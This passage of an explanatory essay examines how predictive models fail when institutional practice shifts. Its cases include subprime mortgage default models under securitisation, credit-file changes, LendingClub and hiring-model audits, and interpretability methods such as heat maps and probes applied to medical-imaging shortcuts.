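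### Loans for sale

*Securitisation* means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. The lender gets its money back immediately, and the investors bear the loss if borrowers default. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

Investors who buy mortgages can rely only on *hard information*, which is what a lender can document and an investor can check. The main facts of this kind are the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The usual American score, FICO, summarises a person's borrowing history but not their income or assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score indicates lower risk. *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns but cannot prove to an investor. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives as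 examples the borrower's job security and any large upcoming expenses. Another example is a suspicion that the appraiser inflated the home's value.

Collecting soft information takes a loan officer's time. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, it is worth the cost only if the lender expects to keep enough of its loans. Suppose an interview suggests that an applicant with a decent score will probably default. If the lender keeps the loan, it expects to lose $20 for every $100 lent. Buyers, who see only the score, would pay $102. If the lender sells a randomly chosen share α of such loans, its expected gain per $100 is

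2α − 20(1 − α)

When α is 0.3, the lender expects to lose $13.40 and turns the applicant down. When α is above about 0.91, it expects a profit and lends regardless of what the interview suggested, so it has no reason to hold one. Buyers in the theory assume that nobody screened the borrowers and pay less for the loans. A lender that did screen could not prove it, so it would get the same lower price.

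A second invented example shows the effect on a model that predicts default. Suppose 100 people with a score of 600 apply, and 12 of them would default if given a loan. After interviews, the lender rejects ten, including six of the 12. Six of the 90 borrowers then default, or 6.7%. Without interviews, the lender accepts everyone and 12% default. A model trained on the first group predicts 6.7% for the second because the scores are the same, even though the interviews lowered the first group's default rate.

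Unlike the hypothetical hospital's model, a default model built before securitisation spread is trained on data from only one lending regime. Those data provide no basis for predicting how risky borrowers with a given credit score will be under the next regime.

### Interest rates and credit scores

If lenders stopped using soft information, interest rates should have depended increasingly on hard information. Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitised subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. For each year, they fitted the interest rate as a weighted sum of the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. These two variables explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, and the share rose fastest after 2000.

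Credit scores may also have become more informative as data on subprime borrowers accumulated, which would give lenders a good reason to rely on them. But better scores would not explain why default models based on them were becoming less accurate.

Interest rates also became more alike among people with the same score. Their standard deviation shrank by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores in the 500s and 0.05 for higher scores. The theory predicts this pattern, since a loan officer's judgement should matter most when the score is weak. The narrowing also counts against the idea that cheaper funding simply led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, because lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, and rates at a given score would have spread out.

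The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reaches the same main conclusions but describes the missing information slightly differently. It contrasts the information lenders reported to investors with what they left out, whether or not a buyer could have verified the omitted information. It also finds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

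### A default model from 1997–2000

The 2009 paper then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime mortgages on average. The model's inputs were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few loan terms. It had separate weights for *low-documentation* loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. The researchers used the model to predict which loans from 2001–2006 would default within two years.

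Among low-documentation loans, the fitted model associated a higher loan-to-value ratio with slightly fewer defaults, other things being equal. This is odd, because borrowing more of a home's price does not make a borrower safer. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had examined applicants with high ratios more closely, although the interest rate, which was also an input, may have accounted for some of the risk. If they are right about the screening, the model attributed an effect of lending practice to the loan itself.

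The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001, and the error kept growing. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. Errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, although both kinds were concentrated in mostly the same areas.

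The researchers ran a placebo test to check whether such a model would fail on any later loans, even when securitisation had changed little. They trained it on low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on loans from 1999, then added the 1999 loans to the training data and predicted defaults for 2000. The average error was indistinguishable from zero. For fully documented loans, it was about zero for 1999 and 1.8 points for 2000, still well below the errors for later years.

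Commercial models had similar problems. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60%.

### Falling house prices

A rival explanation is the fall in house prices. A homeowner who can no longer afford the payments can usually sell if the home is worth more than the loan, but not if it is worth less. Palmer (2015), in *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis*, reports that subprime mortgages from 2006–2007 were roughly three times as likely to default within three years as those from 2003–2004, and attributes a large part of the difference to falling prices.

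Rajan and colleagues allowed for this by giving their model the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. No forecaster could have known this figure when the loan was made, so the test favors the rival explanation. They also refitted the model each year on all earlier loans. The table gives the average gap between actual and predicted default rates, in percentage points.

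| Loans issued in | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Adding house prices left 59% of the refitted model's error for 2005 and 40% for 2006, which the paper summarises as about half. Compared with the original model's error, a third remained for 2005 and a quarter for 2006. But the refitting data also included loans from the years of heavy securitisation, so the improvement from refitting is compatible with either explanation.

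House prices may still explain some of the remaining error. A statewide average understates the fall in the neighbourhoods where prices dropped furthest. The model was also trained mostly on loans followed by rising prices, so it had little data on the effect of a fall.

But falling prices cannot explain the earlier errors. The national price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, after the two-year window had closed for every loan issued in 2004 or earlier. Adding house prices hardly changed the errors for loans from 2001–2004. I think this is the strongest evidence that something other than prices had changed.

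It is less certain that the change was securitisation. All the loans in the study were securitised, and the data did not show what share of its loans each lender sold, so the argument depends on timing and on which borrowers the model made wrong predictions about. Comparisons of sold and unsold loans partly support it. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that prime adjustable-rate mortgages, made to borrowers with better credit, became delinquent at a 30% higher rate when lenders had securitised them privately. Subprime loans at first showed the opposite pattern because some of the worst defaulted before lenders could sell them.

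Earlier studies compared borrowers just above and just below a credit-score cutoff, assuming that lenders could more easily sell loans made to those above it. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, showed that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs even where the probability of securitisation stayed the same. Those comparisons therefore cannot show that securitisation weakened screening.

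*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) presents the most direct challenge. It uses millions of American mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. Both logistic regression and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock argue that the relation between the facts in a loan application and what later happens to the borrower, such as a fall in house prices, changes over time.

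Their result shows that default models can fail without private securitisation, but securitisation may still have made the earlier failure worse. Their own explanation is also less specific, because it does not by itself predict the larger errors that Rajan and colleagues found for low-documentation borrowers.

### Changes in credit files

Lenders also change the data they collect, often for reasons unrelated to risk. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, wrote from experience in credit scoring that "lenders may change their systems and procedures at any time". When a lender starts using a scoring model, the oldest data behind the model are commonly three years old, and it may stay in use for another three years or more.

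Gayler says that credit scorers prefer simple models, in which each input contributes separately, because they expect such relations to last longer than complicated combinations. Kiefer and Mayock's results give some support to this expectation. Training on loans from a mix of economic conditions generally made their logistic regressions more stable but did little for a random forest. However, the model that failed in the subprime market was also a logistic regression, so its simplicity did not prevent the failure.

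Several changes since Gayler wrote have altered what American credit files contain. Their effects on scoring models are mostly a matter of inference.

Under the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law passed in 2020, lenders that agreed to let a borrower postpone payments had to keep reporting the loan as current if it was up to date before the agreement. Someone who had lost a job and stopped paying could therefore have the same clean credit record as someone who had paid every month. A model built before the law would probably have underestimated the first person's risk.

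Forbearance, the postponement of payments, also makes it harder to tell who has defaulted. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested mortgage models on loans from 2020–2021 and describes those loans' default labels as distorted by forbearance. Tan's method uses economic conditions to adjust how a model summarises a borrower's history. On 2008-crisis loans from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, it raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.021. On the pandemic loans, the gain was a quarter to a third as large. The distorted labels may have contributed to the smaller gain, but the two periods also differed economically, so the comparison does not measure the effect of forbearance on a model's accuracy.

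During the 2010s, several large card issuers stopped telling credit bureaus how much their customers paid each month. Without that figure, a model cannot easily distinguish a person who clears a $3,000 balance every month from one who carries it as debt. The empty field might also indicate which bank issued the card. If the banks' customers differ in risk, a model could use the empty field as a shortcut for predicting risk, much as the pneumonia models could use traces of the hospital in an X-ray.

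The three national credit bureaus removed paid medical debts from credit reports in 2022 and those under $500 in 2023. A score that counted these debts would rise for the people affected without any change in their finances, while one that already ignored medical debt should hardly change.

Serious delinquencies on federal student loans reappeared in credit files in early 2025, and some borrowers' credit scores fell. The government had paused payments on these loans in 2020, and missed payments stayed out of credit files until late 2024. A model trained on files from the years between would have had almost no examples of these delinquencies, so it would have had to treat them like other missed payments, which may carry a different risk. Some borrowers had been in difficulty for a year or more before their scores fell.

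### LendingClub loans from 2013 and 2016

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans issued in 2013 through LendingClub, an American online lender, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans.

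The researchers used logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. They fixed their thresholds before looking at the results, so that they could not choose them to suit a conclusion. The audit has five layers:

- **Performance on later loans.** AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans, slightly higher than on held-out loans from 2013.
- **Comparison with a newer model.** The researchers trained further models on most of the 2016 loans and tested old and new on the rest. The new ones scored 0.013 higher on average, and the threshold for a small gap was 0.02.
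- **Calibration.** The researchers sorted loans into ten equal groups by predicted risk and averaged the gaps between predicted and actual default rates. The average gap was 7 to 8 percentage points, against a limit of 5.
- **Stability of single inputs.** They measured how well each input alone predicted default in each year. For numerical inputs, the change was about 2.5 times what random splits of the data produced, which they classed as moderate. For categories it was 1.4 times.
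- **A positive control.** They altered some of the 2016 labels to create a known change in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default, and checked whether the audit detected it.

The gap of 0.013 might have counted as a shift under the lower threshold that Ji and colleagues used for insurance claims. But part of the gap may come from sample size, because the newer models were trained on about 100,000 more loans.

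To see what kind of calibration error they had, Shoeibi and colleagues moved every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original probability, p′ is the corrected one, and b is the same for every loan. If b multiplies the odds of default by 1.64, for example, a prediction of 15.6% becomes 23.3% and one of 30% becomes 41%. The ranking of the loans stays the same. The researchers chose b to make the average prediction match the actual default rate in 2016, which removed 64–93% of the calibration error. A lender could not have made this correction in advance, because it requires knowing how many of the new loans will default.

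The subprime model would have been harder to repair. Its errors were concentrated among borrowers with weak scores. By a standard measure of fit, its predictions explained 7% of the variation in defaults among the original loans but only about 1% among those from 2006.

The LendingClub audit could have missed a real change in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default, even one that affected several percent of the loans. As a positive control, the researchers changed 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the labels, using a rule based on credit scores and borrowers' debts relative to income. They counted a change as detected if the gap between old and new models grew by at least 0.05. Only the largest change clearly met this threshold with the random forest, and none did with logistic regression. The models were also weak, which makes a subtle change harder to find.

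The audit could not establish why the recorded default rate rose. LendingClub may have attracted riskier borrowers or changed whom it accepted. The increase could also be an artifact of the dataset, which includes only loans that had ended in repayment or default by some undocumented date. Suppose 15 of every 100 loans issued in 2013 eventually default, and the same is true for 2016. All the 2013 loans have ended by that date, so their recorded default rate is 15%. Of every 100 loans from 2016, 15 have defaulted, 50 have been repaid early and 35 are still being paid. The dataset leaves out those 35, so the recorded default rate for 2016 is 15 out of 65, or 23%.

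In that case, recalibrating the model to 23% would make its predictions worse for new applicants. The dataset does not record the length of each loan or when its compilers checked the outcomes, so the researchers could not tell how much of the increase arose this way. With that information, they could compare loans from both years after the same amount of time.

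## Past hiring decisions

Employers, like lenders, see outcomes only for the people they accept. Hiring records have a further weakness in that they mostly record decisions: who applied, whom the recruiters interviewed, and who received and accepted an offer. They also include ratings of those who stayed, but these are managers' opinions.

Performance ratings also exist for only a small share of applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a large American firm that received 48,719 applications in 2016 and 2017. Its recruiters interviewed 2,617 of these applicants, and only 296 had a performance rating. With so few ratings, developers usually train models on a decision made earlier in the hiring process. Some vendors predict whom recruiters will interview, while others predict who will be hired but count everyone who never got an interview as a failure.

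Changing the selection policy changes who gets hired, so a model trained only on employees can fail as the invented default model did when the lender stopped interviewing. It can even rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose 100 people with a degree and 100 without one apply for the same job. The employer hires everyone with a degree, and 60% of them do well. It gives the others a practical test and hires the 20 who pass, of whom 80% do well. Of the 80 who fail, only 30% would have done well. A model given the degree but not the test result learns that people without a degree make better employees. If the employer then drops the test and hires everyone, the model still predicts that 80% of people without a degree will do well, but only 40% will.

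### St George's Hospital Medical School

*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a program for choosing which applicants to interview at St George's, a London medical school. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, began developing it in the 1970s to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen analysed how the staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings.

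The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program used this information in its score and gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview for this reason alone.

The panel's gradings were a proxy label for aptitude for medicine. A program that copied the panel's prejudices would score well against those gradings, so the high correlation was not reassuring. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected an existing bias. From 1982 the program did all the initial screening, so the selectors presumably stopped producing new gradings to compare it with. If their attitudes had changed after that, the program would have kept applying the old ones.

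Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Many of the staff involved in selection did not know what it contained, and those who did had not reported the bias. Nor was the bias obvious from the student body, as 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. It is hard to judge bias from such figures without also knowing the share of applicants with such names.

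According to Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988), the commission published its report in February 1988, and the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that most colleagues ostracised him for exposing the program and that he heard he had lost any chance of becoming a professor.

### Amazon's résumé tool

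Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is better known but less well documented. Nearly everything public about it comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project.

A team at Amazon reportedly began in 2014 to build programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the programs were not treating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. The programs marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

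Amazon made the tool neutral to the terms it had identified, but could not rule out that the tool would discriminate in other ways. The researchers who tried to remove clues from knee X-rays had the same difficulty. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* dates the end of the project to early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason for ending it, since Reuters also reported that the tool's results were almost random.

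The usual explanation for the tool's bias against women, that most of the résumés came from men, is incomplete. If Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have helped to predict who was hired. Either Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or the tool was scoring how closely a résumé resembled earlier ones. Both are consistent with the public description that the tool learned from patterns in past résumés. Later accounts, such as Privacy International's and Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), draw on Reuters and add no independent evidence.

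### Copying recruiters or exploring

Li and colleagues had a record of what happened after the screening decision, which both earlier cases lack. Their data cover 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the firm hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

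The researchers built three models. The first imitated the recruiters by predicting whom they would interview. The second, a standard *supervised* model, learned from past interviewees and predicted who would be hired if interviewed. The third explored. It made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for applicants unlike those it had learned from:

score = p(x) + 1.96 · √((x − x̄)ᵀ V<sup>−1</sup> (x − x̄))

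Here x is the list of the applicant's characteristics, p(x) is the predicted chance of being hired, x̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much the characteristics vary in the training data. Suppose the model uses a single characteristic, which 100 of the 2,500 people in the training data have. An applicant with it gets a bonus of about 0.19, and one without it gets 0.008. With four times as many people in the same proportions, both bonuses would be half as large, so the model explores less as the training data grows.

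Li and colleagues trained the models on applicants from 2016–2017. The supervised and exploring models then chose whom to interview among the 39,947 applicants from 2018 and early 2019, and were updated after every 100 applicants. The table compares their choices with the recruiters'.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |
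| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models selected. The researchers inferred those people's chances from interviewees with similar records. This method would fail if recruiters had spotted something in the résumés that the data lacked. The researchers could check for this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters had seen such signs of quality, the firm should have hired a larger share of the interviewees chosen by strict recruiters than of those chosen by lenient ones, but it did not.

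The model that imitated the recruiters worked badly. Among interviewees, its scores had almost no relation to who was hired. When it and the supervised model each selected a share of the interviewees, their selections often differed. The firm had hired 5–8% of the people selected only by the imitating model and 17–20% of those selected only by the supervised model. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have meant choosing the worse one, because the imitating model had an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting interviews, while the supervised model had only 0.64 for predicting hires.

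Hiring is still the firm's decision, so all these models could inherit a bias from the managers who vote on offers. The few performance ratings give some reassurance. Employees whom the imitating model favoured were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating, while those whom the other models scored higher tended to get better ratings. But the firm had ratings only for people it had interviewed and hired.

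Neither the supervised nor the exploring model showed signs of learning over the 16 months, so Li and colleagues simulated a larger change. They raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed, and left other applicants' quality unchanged. The exploring model adjusted quickly. The supervised model took much longer, because it rarely selected Black applicants and so gained little data on their outcomes. Retraining on recent data is therefore a weak remedy when the model's own selections determine what those data contain.

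### When software writes the cover letter

Applicants can also start a new regime. Tailoring a cover letter to one job used to take time, so employers could treat it as a sign that the applicant was willing to make an effort. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could produce a tailored letter in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one was tailored to the job. The site introduced its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 in the final months of the data, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT.

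Before ChatGPT, each extra point on a hired worker's letter was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the final months, the association was indistinguishable from zero. Time spent on the application, the researchers' measure of effort, still predicted success about as well as before, but employers could no longer identify diligent workers by their letters.

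A screening model fitted to the earlier data would not have reflected this. If it had learned the old relation, it would have rated an average proposal from the AI tool about 12 percentage points more likely to get a five-star result than an average older one. Galdin and Silbert avoided a related error in their own scoring by choosing not to train a model on the outcomes of applications from before ChatGPT, because what predicted success then depended on how the market worked.

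A model trained on employers' choices would have gone out of date as well. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications on the same site, from three months before its writing tool appeared to five months after. They measured tailoring by the keywords a cover letter shared with the job post. The relation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant) weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so tailoring also became less useful to people who still wrote their own letters.

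Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews instead, and the relation between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger. A model retrained on these newer decisions would probably favour established workers over newcomers. GPT-4, a stronger language model, came out a month before the site's tool, so the tool may not have caused the whole change.

Generative AI seems to have affected other inputs less. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool) compared job applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test before and after ChatGPT's release, and found changes close to zero. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic relation between applicants' reported use of AI and their scores for potential job fit. A model that relies on such tests may have lost little accuracy, although stable average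 scores do not prove that the tests still predict performance.

Rewording an application can also affect the decisions of newer screening models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six open language models on résumés that described the same qualifications with different wording, structure and polish. The models' decisions changed with the presentation. If applicants use AI to polish their résumés, such a model may judge them differently even though their qualifications are the same.

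### Why the public evidence is thin

Public evidence of a policy change with a known date misleading a model is much scarcer in hiring than in medicine or lending. Li and colleagues simulated the change in applicants' quality at the firm they studied. The Freelancer.com studies cover a real change with a known date, but they tracked what letters predicted and did not test an older screening model on newer applicants.

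One reason is that few employers share data comparable to MIMIC-III, which researchers can use to study hospital models, or to the records of individual loans they can use to study credit models. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that companies keep their training data private and their experiments confidential. The published accuracy figures also have a weakness. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that earlier studies compared language models' choices with human ratings or with lists of people already hired. The program at St George's would have done well on such a test because it copied past decisions.

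Even a large dataset may lack the facts needed to explain a disparity. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of a public employment service that covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022, across seven human and automated stages. The audit found disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics that were not visible in the overall averages. But the records did not include the candidates' qualifications or what happened to them later with the employer, so the audit could not separate the software's effects from the staff's.

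## Finding the dependence inside a model

Comparing a model's scores across years or hospitals can show that the model depends on institutional practice, but not which practice or how. To investigate this, researchers can examine the model itself with *interpretability* methods. Some show which rules the model has learned or which parts of an input affected a prediction. Others show what information its representation holds, or how changing that information affects the prediction.

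*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a simpler method, which learns readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

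*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the link between asthma and lower pneumonia mortality was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low.

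The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team chose logistic regression instead, although its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks.

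Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible model that people can still read:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>i,j</sub> f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β<sub>0</sub> sets the baseline. Each f<sub>j</sub> is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each f<sub>ij</sub> does the same for a pair of inputs. If the baseline risk is 10%, a term of −0.3 lowers it to 7.6%. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate here.

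Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Other curves reflected how people had prepared the data. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as 0. Risk also jumped slightly at age 67, possibly because of retirement and a change of insurance. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, advises caution about jumps at round numbers, because human, social or policy effects almost always cause them.

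A user can delete the asthma term or redraw its curve without retraining the model. But the data cannot supply the right curve, because they include few asthmatics who went without intensive care. The edit would probably also lower the model's score on patients from the same hospitals, where asthmatics did die less often, so the dangerous, unedited version would do better on an ordinary test. The unedited model is also better for an insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care, as Caruana notes in his slides.

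Nobody can tell from the asthma curve alone that it comes from hospital practice, because a factor that truly protected patients would produce the same curve. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor and worked out that hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once. The doctors needed medical knowledge to recognise the problem and knowledge of admission practice to explain it. Perhaps nobody would have asked if the practice had produced a plausible rule. For example, if doctors treated very old patients less aggressively, the model would show a higher risk for them, as everyone expects.

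### Heat maps

Image models take pixels as inputs, so they have no separate curve for asthma that a user could inspect. A *heat map* instead colours each part of an image by how much it affected the prediction, often by calculating how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If the heat map highlights the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, the model may depend on the token.

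Highlighting works best when the cue is in one place. When the cue is the contrast of the whole image, there is no single spot to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found cues of this kind in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, where sharpness and contrast helped separate patients with COVID-19 from those without. Three other collections showed no such difference.

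*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested heat maps on networks with known shortcuts. The researchers added a visual cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single category. In one task, the network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the tag appeared only on children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network used the cue, the researchers added it to images from other categories. They counted the network as relying on the cue if this changed its answer to the category that had carried the cue in training more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10%.

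The researchers tried four kinds of heat map and scored each map on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps of networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of networks that did not rely on it also highlighted the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a network uses it. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

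Someone who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the sound and faulty networks produced different maps with three of the four methods (the maps' similarity was 0.35 to 0.39). But a hospital that has only the faulty network cannot make this comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). They warned one group about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw heat maps, and others the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A third set saw a *concept test*, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "tag". The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

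| Shown with the predictions | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may be effective.

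Some heat maps may not depend much on the model. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones. Such maps may simply trace the edges in an image.

### Probes for the scanner and the site

A probe can detect a cue that is spread over the whole image because it works on the model's representation rather than on pixels. Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, probed a network that distinguishes people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people. Their dataset contained 1,880 brain scans from 41 centres, made on 19 scanner models. The network classified 74% of the test scans correctly.

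The researchers then froze all but the last layer of the network and trained new last layers to predict other things from the same representation. These identified the scanner model for 79% of scans, the site for 71% and the person's sex for 75%, although nobody had given the network this information. The result for sex is weaker than it looks, because guessing "male" every time would have been right for 65% of the test scans.

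A model can represent information without using it in its prediction. In this database, 46% of the men and 46% of the women had Parkinson's, so knowing someone's sex would not by itself help the network predict the diagnosis. Knowing the site would help a great deal, because the share of people with Parkinson's varied between sites and one source supplied only healthy people.

To test whether the network used the site, Souza and colleagues ran a *mediation analysis*. This splits the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis into a part that runs through a third variable, here the site that the probe predicted, and a remainder. The part that ran through the site was about as large as the remainder (1.50 against 1.49). When the third variable was the scanner, that part was much smaller than the remainder (0.73 against 2.00).

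This suggests, but does not prove, that the network recognised sites, because the probe and the diagnosis rely on the same representation. If one site scanned mostly patients, a probe might identify that site partly by signs of Parkinson's, and the analysis would then attribute to the site what the network had learned about the disease. The robustness index for tissue slides also cannot show whether a classifier uses the medical centre.

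### Combining thirteen detectors

Probes can also miss information that is present. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents software with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and compares 13 that do not need access to the inside of the model. These 13 include probes, a clustering method that checks whether cases from one group clump together, and fairness measures that compare results between groups.

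The researchers first ran 12 of the methods on artificial representations, some with a planted difference between two groups. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was no difference. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms. This rule caught medium and large differences but missed a small one, which only five methods flagged.

They then tested models that turn chest X-rays into representations. On CheXpert, a set of X-rays from Stanford, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the model, and six or seven flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, five or six flagged sex, and five flagged age and race.

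Much of this agreement came from the three methods that always raise an alarm. Without them, the CheXpert counts fall to between three and five out of ten for sex, and three or four for age and race. For the model RAD-DINO, only two methods still flagged race in the Boston X-rays. One of those two also gave constant false alarms on artificial representations of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's representations have 768, so little reliable agreement remains.

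Probes flagged sex in most of the models but never race, while the clustering method flagged race in every one. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is present in a form that a simple classifier cannot easily detect. A probe's failure to find the scanner or the hospital therefore does not prove that the model does not encode it. The study did not test for either. The software could do so if someone had recorded them, but it would detect only whether the information is present.

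### Making an attribute stronger or weaker

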